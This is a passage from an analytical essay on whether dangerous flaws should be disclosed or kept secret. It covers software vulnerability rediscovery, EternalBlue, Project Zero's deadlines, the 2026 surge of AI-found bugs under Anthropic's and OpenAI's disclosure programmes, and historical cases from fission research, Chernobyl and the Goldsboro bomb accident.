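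RAND's estimate is more relevant to secrets like the ones an intelligence agency keeps, although it rests on one small collection that outsiders cannot inspect. The higher figures fit the ordinary flaws that researchers report to large software companies. Both describe a time before AI systems could search for flaws on a large scale, when people did most of the work with simpler tools. Herr and colleagues noted that malicious groups are more likely to use a tool if it is widely available. That is a reason to expect more rediscovery once many people can run the same AI model over the same code.

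### EternalBlue and the flaws that governments keep

Intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret so that they can use them against foreign targets. In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh this use against the risk to the public and decide whether to tell the vendor. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, includes a slide that puts the share of flaws disclosed at more than 91%. That figure doesn't measure how dangerous the undisclosed flaws are.

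In the same talk, Ablon explains why RAND's numbers don't settle whether to disclose a flaw. A low rate of rediscovery may mean that flaws are hard to find, so a secret one is fairly safe. It may also mean that software contains so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one, so disclosing a single flaw adds only modest protection. Both readings favour keeping the flaw secret, but even a small chance that an adversary finds it may be too much if the software runs hospitals and power stations.

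EternalBlue was a tool of the US National Security Agency that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and had warned Microsoft only after learning that the tool had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, attackers released WannaCry, a self-spreading program that used EternalBlue to lock people's files and demand payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. NotPetya, which used the same flaw among other methods, followed on 27 June.

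The NSA's silence delayed the repair. If the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw when it first learned of it, users would have had years to install the patch instead of two months. The slow spread of other patches suggests that some old machines would still have been vulnerable, but probably far fewer. Outsiders cannot judge whether the intelligence gained in those years prevented greater harm.

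Rediscovery rates could not have predicted this outcome, because the secret was stolen. At RAND's rediscovery rate, an agency that keeps a flaw secret for five years has about a 25% chance that someone else finds and discloses it. Adding a 5% annual chance of theft (an invented figure) raises the combined risk to 42%. Theft can also expose a whole collection of working attacks at once, whereas a rediscoverer usually finds one flaw and still has to build the attack.

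The leaked files also offer a crude check on rediscovery. Herr and colleagues note that attackers had already used one of five serious flaws in the leak, and the vendor had patched it. They warn against reading much into this 20%, since nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its collection leaked. In July, when their estimate was still 15% to 20%, Herr had told CyberScoop that a rate so high meant agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine them more aggressively. By October the group had decided it couldn't make strong claims about the government's stock, although it still called for a review of the rules. The theft is arguably a better argument for such a review than the rediscovery rate. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, likewise used WannaCry and NotPetya to show that criminals can turn the flaws a government relies on against everyone else.

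### The car-immobiliser paper

In 2012 Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues from Radboud University in the Netherlands found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a system that stops a car from starting unless it recognises a chip in the key. Volkswagen and many other manufacturers used it. The researchers told the chip's maker in November 2012, about nine months before they planned to present their paper at a conference.

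Volkswagen asked the High Court in London to stop the researchers, and in June 2013 the court barred them from publishing the key details until a full trial. The judge accepted that academic freedom mattered but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars. The court was also concerned about where the researchers had obtained the secret algorithm, which they had worked out from locksmiths' software available online since 2009. After a settlement, the paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

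This case nearly meets the conditions under which silence is better in the exposure model. In 2013 a carmaker could not remotely patch the chip in a key, so publication would have done little to speed repairs to cars already on the road. The two-year delay gave manufacturers time to choose something better for new models and may have prevented some thefts.

The injunction probably gave less protection than it seemed to. Determined thieves could have bought the same locksmiths' software and worked from that. The lawsuit made news around the world, so criminals learned that the weakness existed and that Volkswagen took it seriously. Meanwhile, other researchers could not check the work or suggest remedies. Owners learned of the problem but could not judge how useful a steering-wheel lock would be. Nobody has shown how many thefts the injunction prevented, or whether it hastened or delayed any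 manufacturer's change of chips.

### How 90 days became normal

For years, finders and coordinators disagreed about how long a vendor should have to fix a flaw before it was published. CERT/CC adopted a limit of 45 days in 2000. In 2010, Google's security team proposed 60 days for serious flaws, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, set a limit of 180 days.

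When Google founded Project Zero in July 2014, the team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained publicly that this put customers at risk for the sake of a rule. The next month Project Zero kept the 90-day deadline but added a 14-day grace period for vendors about to release a patch. In 2021 it began withholding technical details for 30 days after a patch released on time, to give users a chance to install it.

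Other research teams and companies adopted Google's 90-day disclosure deadline, partly because Google had shown that it would apply the rule to powerful competitors and to its own products. The length was a workable compromise and was not derived from the theory of optimal deadlines. Ninety days remained the usual deadline until 2026, when AI bug-finding led some organisations to shorten theirs.

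Project Zero's record shows that large vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline. Of the 1,434 flaws that the team handled between February 2015 and July 2019, vendors fixed 1,224 within 90 days and another 174 during the two-week grace period that followed, leaving 36 that missed both. Vendors therefore patched about one flaw in eight during the grace period, when publication was imminent. Some of those patches were no doubt hard to finish, but the deadline probably influenced their timing too.

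## Software flaws found by AI and not yet public

In the year to November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reported more than twice as many software flaws as Google Project Zero did in its first eleven years. Anthropic's models had also found more than 30,000 other possible flaws that the company hadn't yet reported to the people who could fix them. AI now finds flaws much faster than people can check and repair them, so 2026 became a large, unplanned test of expert silence.

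### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers had similar AI models. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public because it thought no company had strong enough safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

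Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Each possible flaw starts as a "candidate", which may not be a real flaw. For some candidates, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw, rates its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends other candidates straight to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

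The table gives totals for open-source projects at all severity levels. Coopersmith (2026) recorded most of the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The later figures come from the same dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) updates about monthly.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
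| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched a somewhat larger share of the more serious flaws. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws that it or others rated high or critical, and maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%.

By November the security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws and judged 6,009 of them real, but had reported only 1,862 to maintainers. The remaining 4,100 or so include some duplicates and bugs that others had already reported. Anthropic attributes the gap to a lack of capacity, so the silence came from a backlog rather than a decision to prevent misuse or protect a reputation. The effect on repairs is the same as if the silence were deliberate, because maintainers can't fix a flaw they don't know about.

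Contracts also caused some of the silence. Anthropic at first required Glasswing partners to keep their discoveries confidential, and Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes criticism that this left smaller organisations exposed. According to Tech Brew, an Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners had asked for the agreements. Anthropic relaxed the terms in June. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that partners could now tell regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, among others, provided they followed the usual norms of disclosure.

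### Why so few patches

In its May update, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of its reports were less than 90 days old. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also wrote that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out slower bugs that had not yet been patched.

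The first reason is now much weaker. By 20 August, all 1,596 reports made by May were at least 90 days old. After an update in late August, the dashboard listed 421 patches for flaws reported at any time. Even if all of those patches were for flaws reported by May, they would cover only 26% of them. The true share could be somewhat higher, since Anthropic misses some patches and later found duplicates among its reports, but it would still be far below the 95.5% of Project Zero's deadlines that vendors met.

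Much of the gap is probably explained by the fact that Project Zero deals largely with big companies that pay people to fix flaws. Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. In the three weeks after it launched Claude Security, a tool it sells to companies for scanning their own code, customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the faster pace mainly to companies fixing code they owned. A company facing a deadline can move staff onto a repair, while volunteers are limited by their free time.

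### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes totals and a few examples while flaws remain unpatched. One example, from May, was a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The AI model built an attack that would have let someone run a convincing fake of a bank's website. Anthropic described the flaw after a patch existed and promised to publish the technical analysis later.

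The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that outsiders had to take too much on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and he called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader replied that nobody could be sure of his denial either without the missing data.

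Anthropic partly addresses this problem with a public ledger of hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and changing one letter of the document produces a completely different string. Anthropic can therefore list the hash of a secret report now and publish the report later, and anyone can check that the two match. It adds the severity ratings to the ledger when it notifies a maintainer, and names the project only when the disclosure period ends.

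Publishing a hash of a hidden finding stops Anthropic from quietly rewriting the finding later. The hash doesn't show that the finding is real or serious. It is also weak evidence of when Anthropic made the finding, because the dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined the ledger after the late-August update. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,736 entries, about a tenth of the 26,153 findings that Anthropic had announced by then. The dashboard reported 421 patches, but the ledger marked only 202 findings as fixed. Separate lists of public advisories also differed from the ledger. VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data and ends the post by inviting readers to try it. The company therefore gains if readers distrust a free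 alternative, although anyone can repeat these counts.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 91% of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This argument is weaker because Anthropic withdraws an entry even when it has only edited the details and so changed the hash, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). A maintainer may also decline to fix a real bug that attackers can't reach in practice.

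The criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers could be playing down flaws in their own work, but the security firms that Anthropic hired also rated many flaws lower than Claude did. In May, they and Anthropic had reviewed 1,752 candidates that Claude considered high or critical, and confirmed that rating for 62.4%. Estimates of the danger from the unreviewed candidates should therefore reduce the number that Claude rated high or critical by a third or more.

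In November Anthropic lowered some of its totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated one another. VulnCheck had been right that the figures needed checking, and it could check them only because Anthropic had published a ledger.

### The same bug within days

AI seems to have made rediscovery much more common than in the 2017 studies. In April and May 2026, open-source developers debated on a public mailing list whether embargoes still made sense (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Greg KH (2026) wrote that maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, were getting reports of the same flaw from different groups within the few days it took to accept a fix. Bagnall (2026) estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

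AI companies can also find the same flaws as each other. The Hacker News (2026) lists four identifiers for flaws that OpenAI found in dnsmasq, a small networking program, and two of them also appear on Anthropic's dashboard.

Bagnall did not say how long the second report took to arrive. If a third of flaws had a second finder within 90 days, the rediscovery rate would be about 13.5% a month, compared with 2.1% for Android, the highest of the 2017 estimates. A flaw kept secret would then have a 13% chance of being rediscovered within 30 days, 18% within 45 days and 96% within two years.

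Not all of those finders are dangerous, and these counts, like the older ones, leave out attackers who don't report what they find. Flaws found more than once also tend to be the easiest for AI to find, so a subtler flaw may stay secret much longer.

Some maintainers have given up on embargoes. Tarreau (2026) argued in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that while developers wait, users remain exposed to anyone who happens to find the same flaw. Tarreau now removes unnecessary details from the notes that accompany a code change and releases the fix as soon as it is ready. Another participant in the debate proposed treating every flaw found by AI as already public.

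Stanley (2026), who coordinates security repairs for several large projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the flood of private reports was also causing more accidental breaches of embargoes, and that developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services for help. Stanley added that many more people could help with the repairs if reports were public from the start.

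Stanley's colleagues defended the existing system, pointing out that some AI companies promise business customers that models won't learn from their data. Even when models do, new material takes about six months to reach them, longer than the projects' 90-day limit on embargoes. They also argued that AI searches are slow and expensive, so saying that someone else could find a flaw with AI amounts to saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. The duplicate reports from Linux and Samba are fairly good evidence against that last point, since several groups are evidently spending the money.

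Bagnall made a better case for some secrecy. AI also makes it easier to turn a patch into an attack, so it matters more that everyone who distributes a program releases the patch on the same day. That requires a short embargo, at least for software that organisations take months to upgrade, though it matters much less for a program that updates itself overnight. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) likewise argued in October that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a human process based on trust. Fox wrote it for Red Hat, which distributes Linux to businesses.

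### Attacks on flaws found by AI

So far, attackers have used flaws found with AI's help at about the usual rate. A higher rate might suggest that AI was giving them a decisive advantage. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI's help and published in the first half of 2026, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that this is in line with the rate for all flaws published in the same period.

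This evidence is reassuring but limited. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Project Glasswing began in April and similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI in May, so most of their discoveries came late in the period or after it. VulnCheck also found that attackers took an average of 80 days to use a published flaw, down from 120 days in 2025. Many of the flaws published in May and June had therefore not been public long enough for attacks to show up in the data. The study also covers only published flaws, so it can't show whether attackers have found the thousands that remain secret.

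Google's count of the zero-day flaws that attackers use bears more directly on whether secrecy protects anyone. Google tracked 90 in 2025, down from a record of 100, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026). These figures predate Mythos Preview, so they are mainly useful as a baseline. Google has since announced the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop an attack on an unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its early discovery of the plan may have prevented this. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and attack.

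### The PHP embargo

A 2026 embargo covered two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The security company Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month private effort in which PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections for their customers.

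Details of the PHP vulnerabilities leaked a day before the embargo was due to end, according to Poireault (2026) in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Chainguard, which supplies ready-made open-source software to businesses, had also shipped the fixes before the embargo lifted. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this, but Barnes (2026) argued in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports did not hold up. PHP's maintainers released the patches early, and some website owners shut down their sites as a precaution, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026).

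Attackers may have known about the flaws before the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the patches came out. Large-scale attempts began soon after the patches. On 24 October, decoy servers recorded attackers running commands, although Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, notes that the decoys' setup made the attack easier. On 26 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were using both flaws and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them.

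The mass break-ins that many people feared had not happened by late October. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that one security company had withdrawn its claim that the flaws had enabled an intrusion at a European government agency. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

Two months of quiet preparation may have prevented a disaster, or the flaws may have been so hard to exploit on ordinary servers that earlier publication would have done little harm. The outcome is consistent with both explanations. The case does show that an embargo becomes fragile when many organisations must prepare for the same patch, because any one of them can end it.

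### Staged plans and shorter deadlines

OpenAI turned its experience with PHP into a general plan for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by using AI models to look for ways around it. Organisations that need time to prepare then get early notice, followed by governments and then a wider circle of distributors and operators. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

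Under this form of tiered access, each organisation learns only what its job requires, which may be a few warning signs to look for or a complete working attack. The maintainers have the final say over who is included, and the group reconsiders its timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it or the repair stalls. OpenAI has asked for advice on how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks. That risk grows quickly with the size of the group. In an invented example where 50 organisations each have an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 64%.

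Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines in response to rediscovery. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026), it explains that a 90-day period made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months. It no longer expects flaws to stay private that long, and it adds that AI can now help write fixes. The new periods apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027.

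| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of high- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait before asking an outside coordinator to reach an unresponsive maintainer | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication of flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

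Anthropic will negotiate a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The policy also excludes findings that no human has reviewed, including those from Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not say what deadline applies to those findings.

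The announcement also revealed that Anthropic had not enforced its old deadline. Some serious flaws were still secret after 90 days, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days. Project Zero's deadlines were effective partly because it kept to them. Maintainers who have seen Anthropic let a 90-day deadline pass may not take a 30-day one seriously until it publishes a flaw.

An earlier publication deadline reduces harm only if it speeds up repairs enough. Suppose attackers find secret flaws at 13.5% a month and published ones at 20% a month, the invented rate used earlier. If a fix takes six months either way, publishing after one month raises the chance that attackers find the flaw before it is fixed from 56% to 68%. If the deadline gets the fix done in two months, the chance falls to 28%. When rediscovery rates are high, an early deadline therefore adds less risk if repairs don't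 speed up, and can prevent quite a lot of harm if they do.

Judging by the patch figures, many volunteer maintainers will probably miss a 30-day deadline. Anthropic says it will include a proposed patch or workaround in its reports where it can, and will agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending one project a large batch. This help may do more to get flaws fixed than the deadline does.

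### HAWK, a flaw with no users to protect

HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers built it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers and proposed it as a US standard. It had survived two years of expert review when Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Anthropic published the work on 28 July 2026, and HAWK's designers withdrew the method the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

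Publishing the flaw was clearly right here because nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so attackers had nothing to attack. The fix required a decision by a small group of designers, and nobody had to install a patch. If the flaw had been kept secret and HAWK had become a standard, manufacturers might have built it into millions of devices, while anyone with a similar model and $100,000 could have found the same weakness.

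The decision whether to publish would have been much harder if cars or bank cards had already used HAWK. Forgers would then have learned of the weakness from the publication years before owners could replace the hardware, much as Volkswagen feared with its car keys.

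## Case histories from nuclear weapons and nuclear power

German chemists found in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons, the process could sustain itself in a reactor, or perhaps in a bomb. Nobody could patch this, because it was a fact of nature. Under the exposure model, the case for silence is strongest when no repair is possible.

### Szilard and the graphite measurements

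The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In early 1939, while working at Columbia University, he asked colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

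By the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a workable scheme. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and even Fermi agreed to go along with the majority.

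Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They thought a bomb was many years away and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. They had probably also seen a news release that wrongly implied Americans had already published their main result. In April they reported that each split released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart links this paper to the start of official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. As in the unilateralist's curse, one team could end the secrecy for everyone by publishing.

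The second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a common form of carbon, could serve as the moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him too, and he complied. German physicists then made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

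Weart argues that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The measurement was hard to repeat. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 history of the bomb project, quotes Pegram on how difficult it was to get accurate results without large quantities of material. Publication would also have informed other capable groups. Soviet scientists did not seriously consider carbon at first, and the French team that fled to Britain steered British work towards heavy water.

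The case that silence stopped a German bomb is much weaker. Historians of the German project, including Mark Walker, have pointed out that in 1941 the physicist Wilhelm Hanle traced the error to impurities in the graphite. The army judged that purer graphite would cost too much when heavy water was already coming from Norway. In early 1942 it also concluded that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the project. With a correct figure in 1940, Germany might have built a working reactor, but a bomb would still have needed an industrial effort that its leaders never ordered. The silence probably delayed the German physicists, but it is doubtful that it prevented a bomb.

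In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for releasing nuclear energy. In June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the same process. In July the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker set out a similar idea in a secret report. Turner's silence therefore kept little from Germany for long, though it avoided giving other governments a complete argument.

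Protests about the Berkeley paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee that screened American papers on fission before publication. Scientists ran the committee without government participation. The screening had at least one unwanted effect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried work on fission, inferred that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. Soviet spies had already obtained British documents on the subject, so his warning probably mattered less than it would have otherwise.

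The silence about graphite lasted about five years and ended when the US government published its history in August 1945. By then the government had long since taken over from the volunteers. In 1946 Congress made secrecy the legal default for information about nuclear weapons and materials.

### Chernobyl's known design flaw

Szilard was trying to keep knowledge from an enemy, but Soviet reactor designers had no such reason to keep quiet about a flaw that could cause an accident. Unless a saboteur could use the flaw, keeping it secret doesn't make the reactor safer, though it can protect reputations or avoid alarm. Suppose a flaw has a 2% chance of causing an accident each year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of an accident before the repair is about 18% if the repair takes ten years, and about 2% if publicity gets it done in one.

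The reactors at Chernobyl were RBMKs, a Soviet design with two dangerous properties. When more of the cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up, producing still more heat and steam. The control rods, which operators inserted to slow or stop the reaction, had graphite sections at their lower ends. When fully withdrawn rods were inserted, these sections pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. In some conditions, an emergency shutdown could therefore cause a power surge.

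Soviet experts learned about these problems in stages. An accident at the Leningrad plant in November 1975 released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, but a government commission set up afterwards understood that the design was at fault. Scientists at the Kurchatov Institute, which provided scientific direction for the RBMK, wanted a faster emergency shutdown system. A 1991 report by a commission of the Soviet nuclear safety regulator, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), concluded that the people in charge of running RBMK plants never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident.

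In late 1983, engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl measured the surge caused by the control rods. The Chernobyl reactor was Unit 4, which exploded less than two and a half years later. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about the effect and said changes would follow. He proposed a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but nobody imposed it, and the matter was apparently forgotten. Many people seem to have believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

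The operators had a rule that could have protected them, but they did not know all the reasons for it. After the Leningrad accident, the regulations required them to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core. According to an account in Nuclear Engineering International, the Chernobyl staff thought this limit was meant to help them keep power evenly spread through the core. Nobody had explained that withdrawing too many rods also strengthened the effect of steam and could turn an emergency shutdown into a power surge. The equipment that calculated the equivalent number of rods stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to update it.

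On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl who were preparing a test let the reactivity margin fall below the equivalent of 15 control rods. They then started the test at much lower power than planned. The reactor was destroyed soon after they began an emergency shutdown, and the control rods probably contributed decisively to the power surge.

Soviet officials told a meeting in Vienna that August that the operators had broken a series of rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that the officials also appeared to accept that one flaw, the effect of steam, had contributed to the accident. The officials did not mention the control rods. INSAG, a group of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), largely accepted their account in its first report.

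INSAG revised its view in 1992. In 1986 it had written that safety procedures forbade running the reactor for long at low power, but it now found that no such ban had existed. Operators had also received permission to disconnect the emergency cooling system. INSAG put more weight on the reactor's design and on the failure to exchange safety information, and said it was "reprehensible" that such a design flaw had gone uncorrected for so long. It still considered some of the operators' decisions very poor, especially changing the test plan on the spot. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test and went to prison over the accident, thought even this version blamed the staff too much. In Nuclear Engineering International, he argued that if a reactor can explode under conditions that operators can't avoid, the only answer is to forbid its use.

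The Chernobyl accident might still have happened if the Soviet Union had kept fewer secrets but had the same institutions. The designers knew about the reactor's flaws and didn't repair them. Other plants received the warning about the control rods in 1983 and didn't act on it either. The regulator was too weak to insist on repairs, and managers were under pressure to produce electricity. The 1991 commission thought the designers themselves had not worked out how bad the consequences could be.

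Secrecy had two fairly clear effects, however. Operators who knew what the Leningrad accident had really shown would have had a much stronger reason to keep to the limit of 15 rods, though nobody can know whether they would have done so that night. Secrecy also kept capable outsiders from checking the design. Once the Soviet delegation released some of the data in Vienna, foreign analysts found that the official explanation did not fully account for the surge and suggested the control rods as a further cause. They took about a year to bring into the open a flaw that insiders had left in place since at least 1983, and Soviet experts publicly acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

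Within six weeks of the accident, the authorities had announced the main technical measures, including doubling the minimum number of rods to 30. They later installed a shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds instead of 18. How quickly the authorities acted shows that practical remedies already existed, but it is weaker evidence of what publicity alone would have achieved, because they were responding to a disaster.

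### Goldsboro and the Drell panel

American officials kept a near miss secret for much longer. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to DW's *Singularly assured destruction* (2013), one was 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The public knew about the crash, but for decades had no official account of how close that bomb had come to exploding.

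Engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, wrote an analysis the next month, which the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) made public 53 years later. One bomb had gone through most of the steps that lead to detonation, and a single safety switch had stopped it. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes an internal Sandia film in which engineers mention some 30 other incidents where this kind of switch had operated by accident. These incidents suggest that the switch was not fully reliable, but they don't give a failure rate, because the count leaves out how often the switches worked properly.

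Smithsonian Magazine reports that the military insisted for years that the bombs had never been in danger of detonating. A popular account published in the 1960s claimed otherwise. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety expert at Sandia, reviewed that account in a secret memo. He found mistakes, including an exaggerated figure for the bomb's power, but agreed that only one switch had prevented a major catastrophe. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo in 2013. Until then, the public had only the flawed account and a denial that the government's own expert thought was wrong.

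The most senior officials knew of the danger despite the secrecy. At a meeting in January 1963, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that a nuclear explosion had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance". Information moved less easily between agencies. The person who surveyed weapons safety for Sandia in 1959 had to collect accident data from reluctant armed services and asked for a regular channel to share it. Bill Stevens, who took charge of a new safety department at Sandia in 1968, was not convinced that accidents posed a grave threat until he read reports on past ones.

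Insiders did make some changes without public pressure. A programme to remove one part that failed at Goldsboro had begun before the crash, and the engineers asked for it to go faster. In 1968 the Pentagon set a limit of one in a million on the chance that a weapon would cause a nuclear explosion in an accident. Bombers also stopped flying with nuclear weapons on routine alert that year (Arms Control Wonk, 2013), although this followed two more crashes, in Spain and Greenland, that nobody could hide.

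Older weapons were a harder problem. Sandia had developed better safety features by the early 1970s, and its managers formally questioned the safety of bombs on alert aircraft in the autumn of 1974 (Stevens, 2001, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*). A later review named four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted its recommendations in principle in 1979, but the government did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. Ignorance can't explain the delay, because Sandia's engineers briefed more than 5,000 outsiders, many of them senior officials, between 1975 and 1990, and the Departments of Defense and Energy sent the president a report on weapons safety every year from 1980.

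The deadlock broke between 1988 and 1990. A government review in 1988 warned that the risk of an accident was unacceptably high. Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia vice-president, had campaigned for the changes since 1973. In 1989 he briefed Senator John Glenn, who took the matter to the energy secretary. Peurifoy also helped the Washington Post with articles published in spring 1990. In June the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered one type of missile off the bombers kept ready for take-off.

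Congress then asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, for an independent review. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), found that serious issues "known for at least a decade remained unattended for so many years". The physicists attributed the delay to the government's decisions during the Cold War to put military performance ahead of safety and to spend its limited budget on new weapons instead of modifying old ones.

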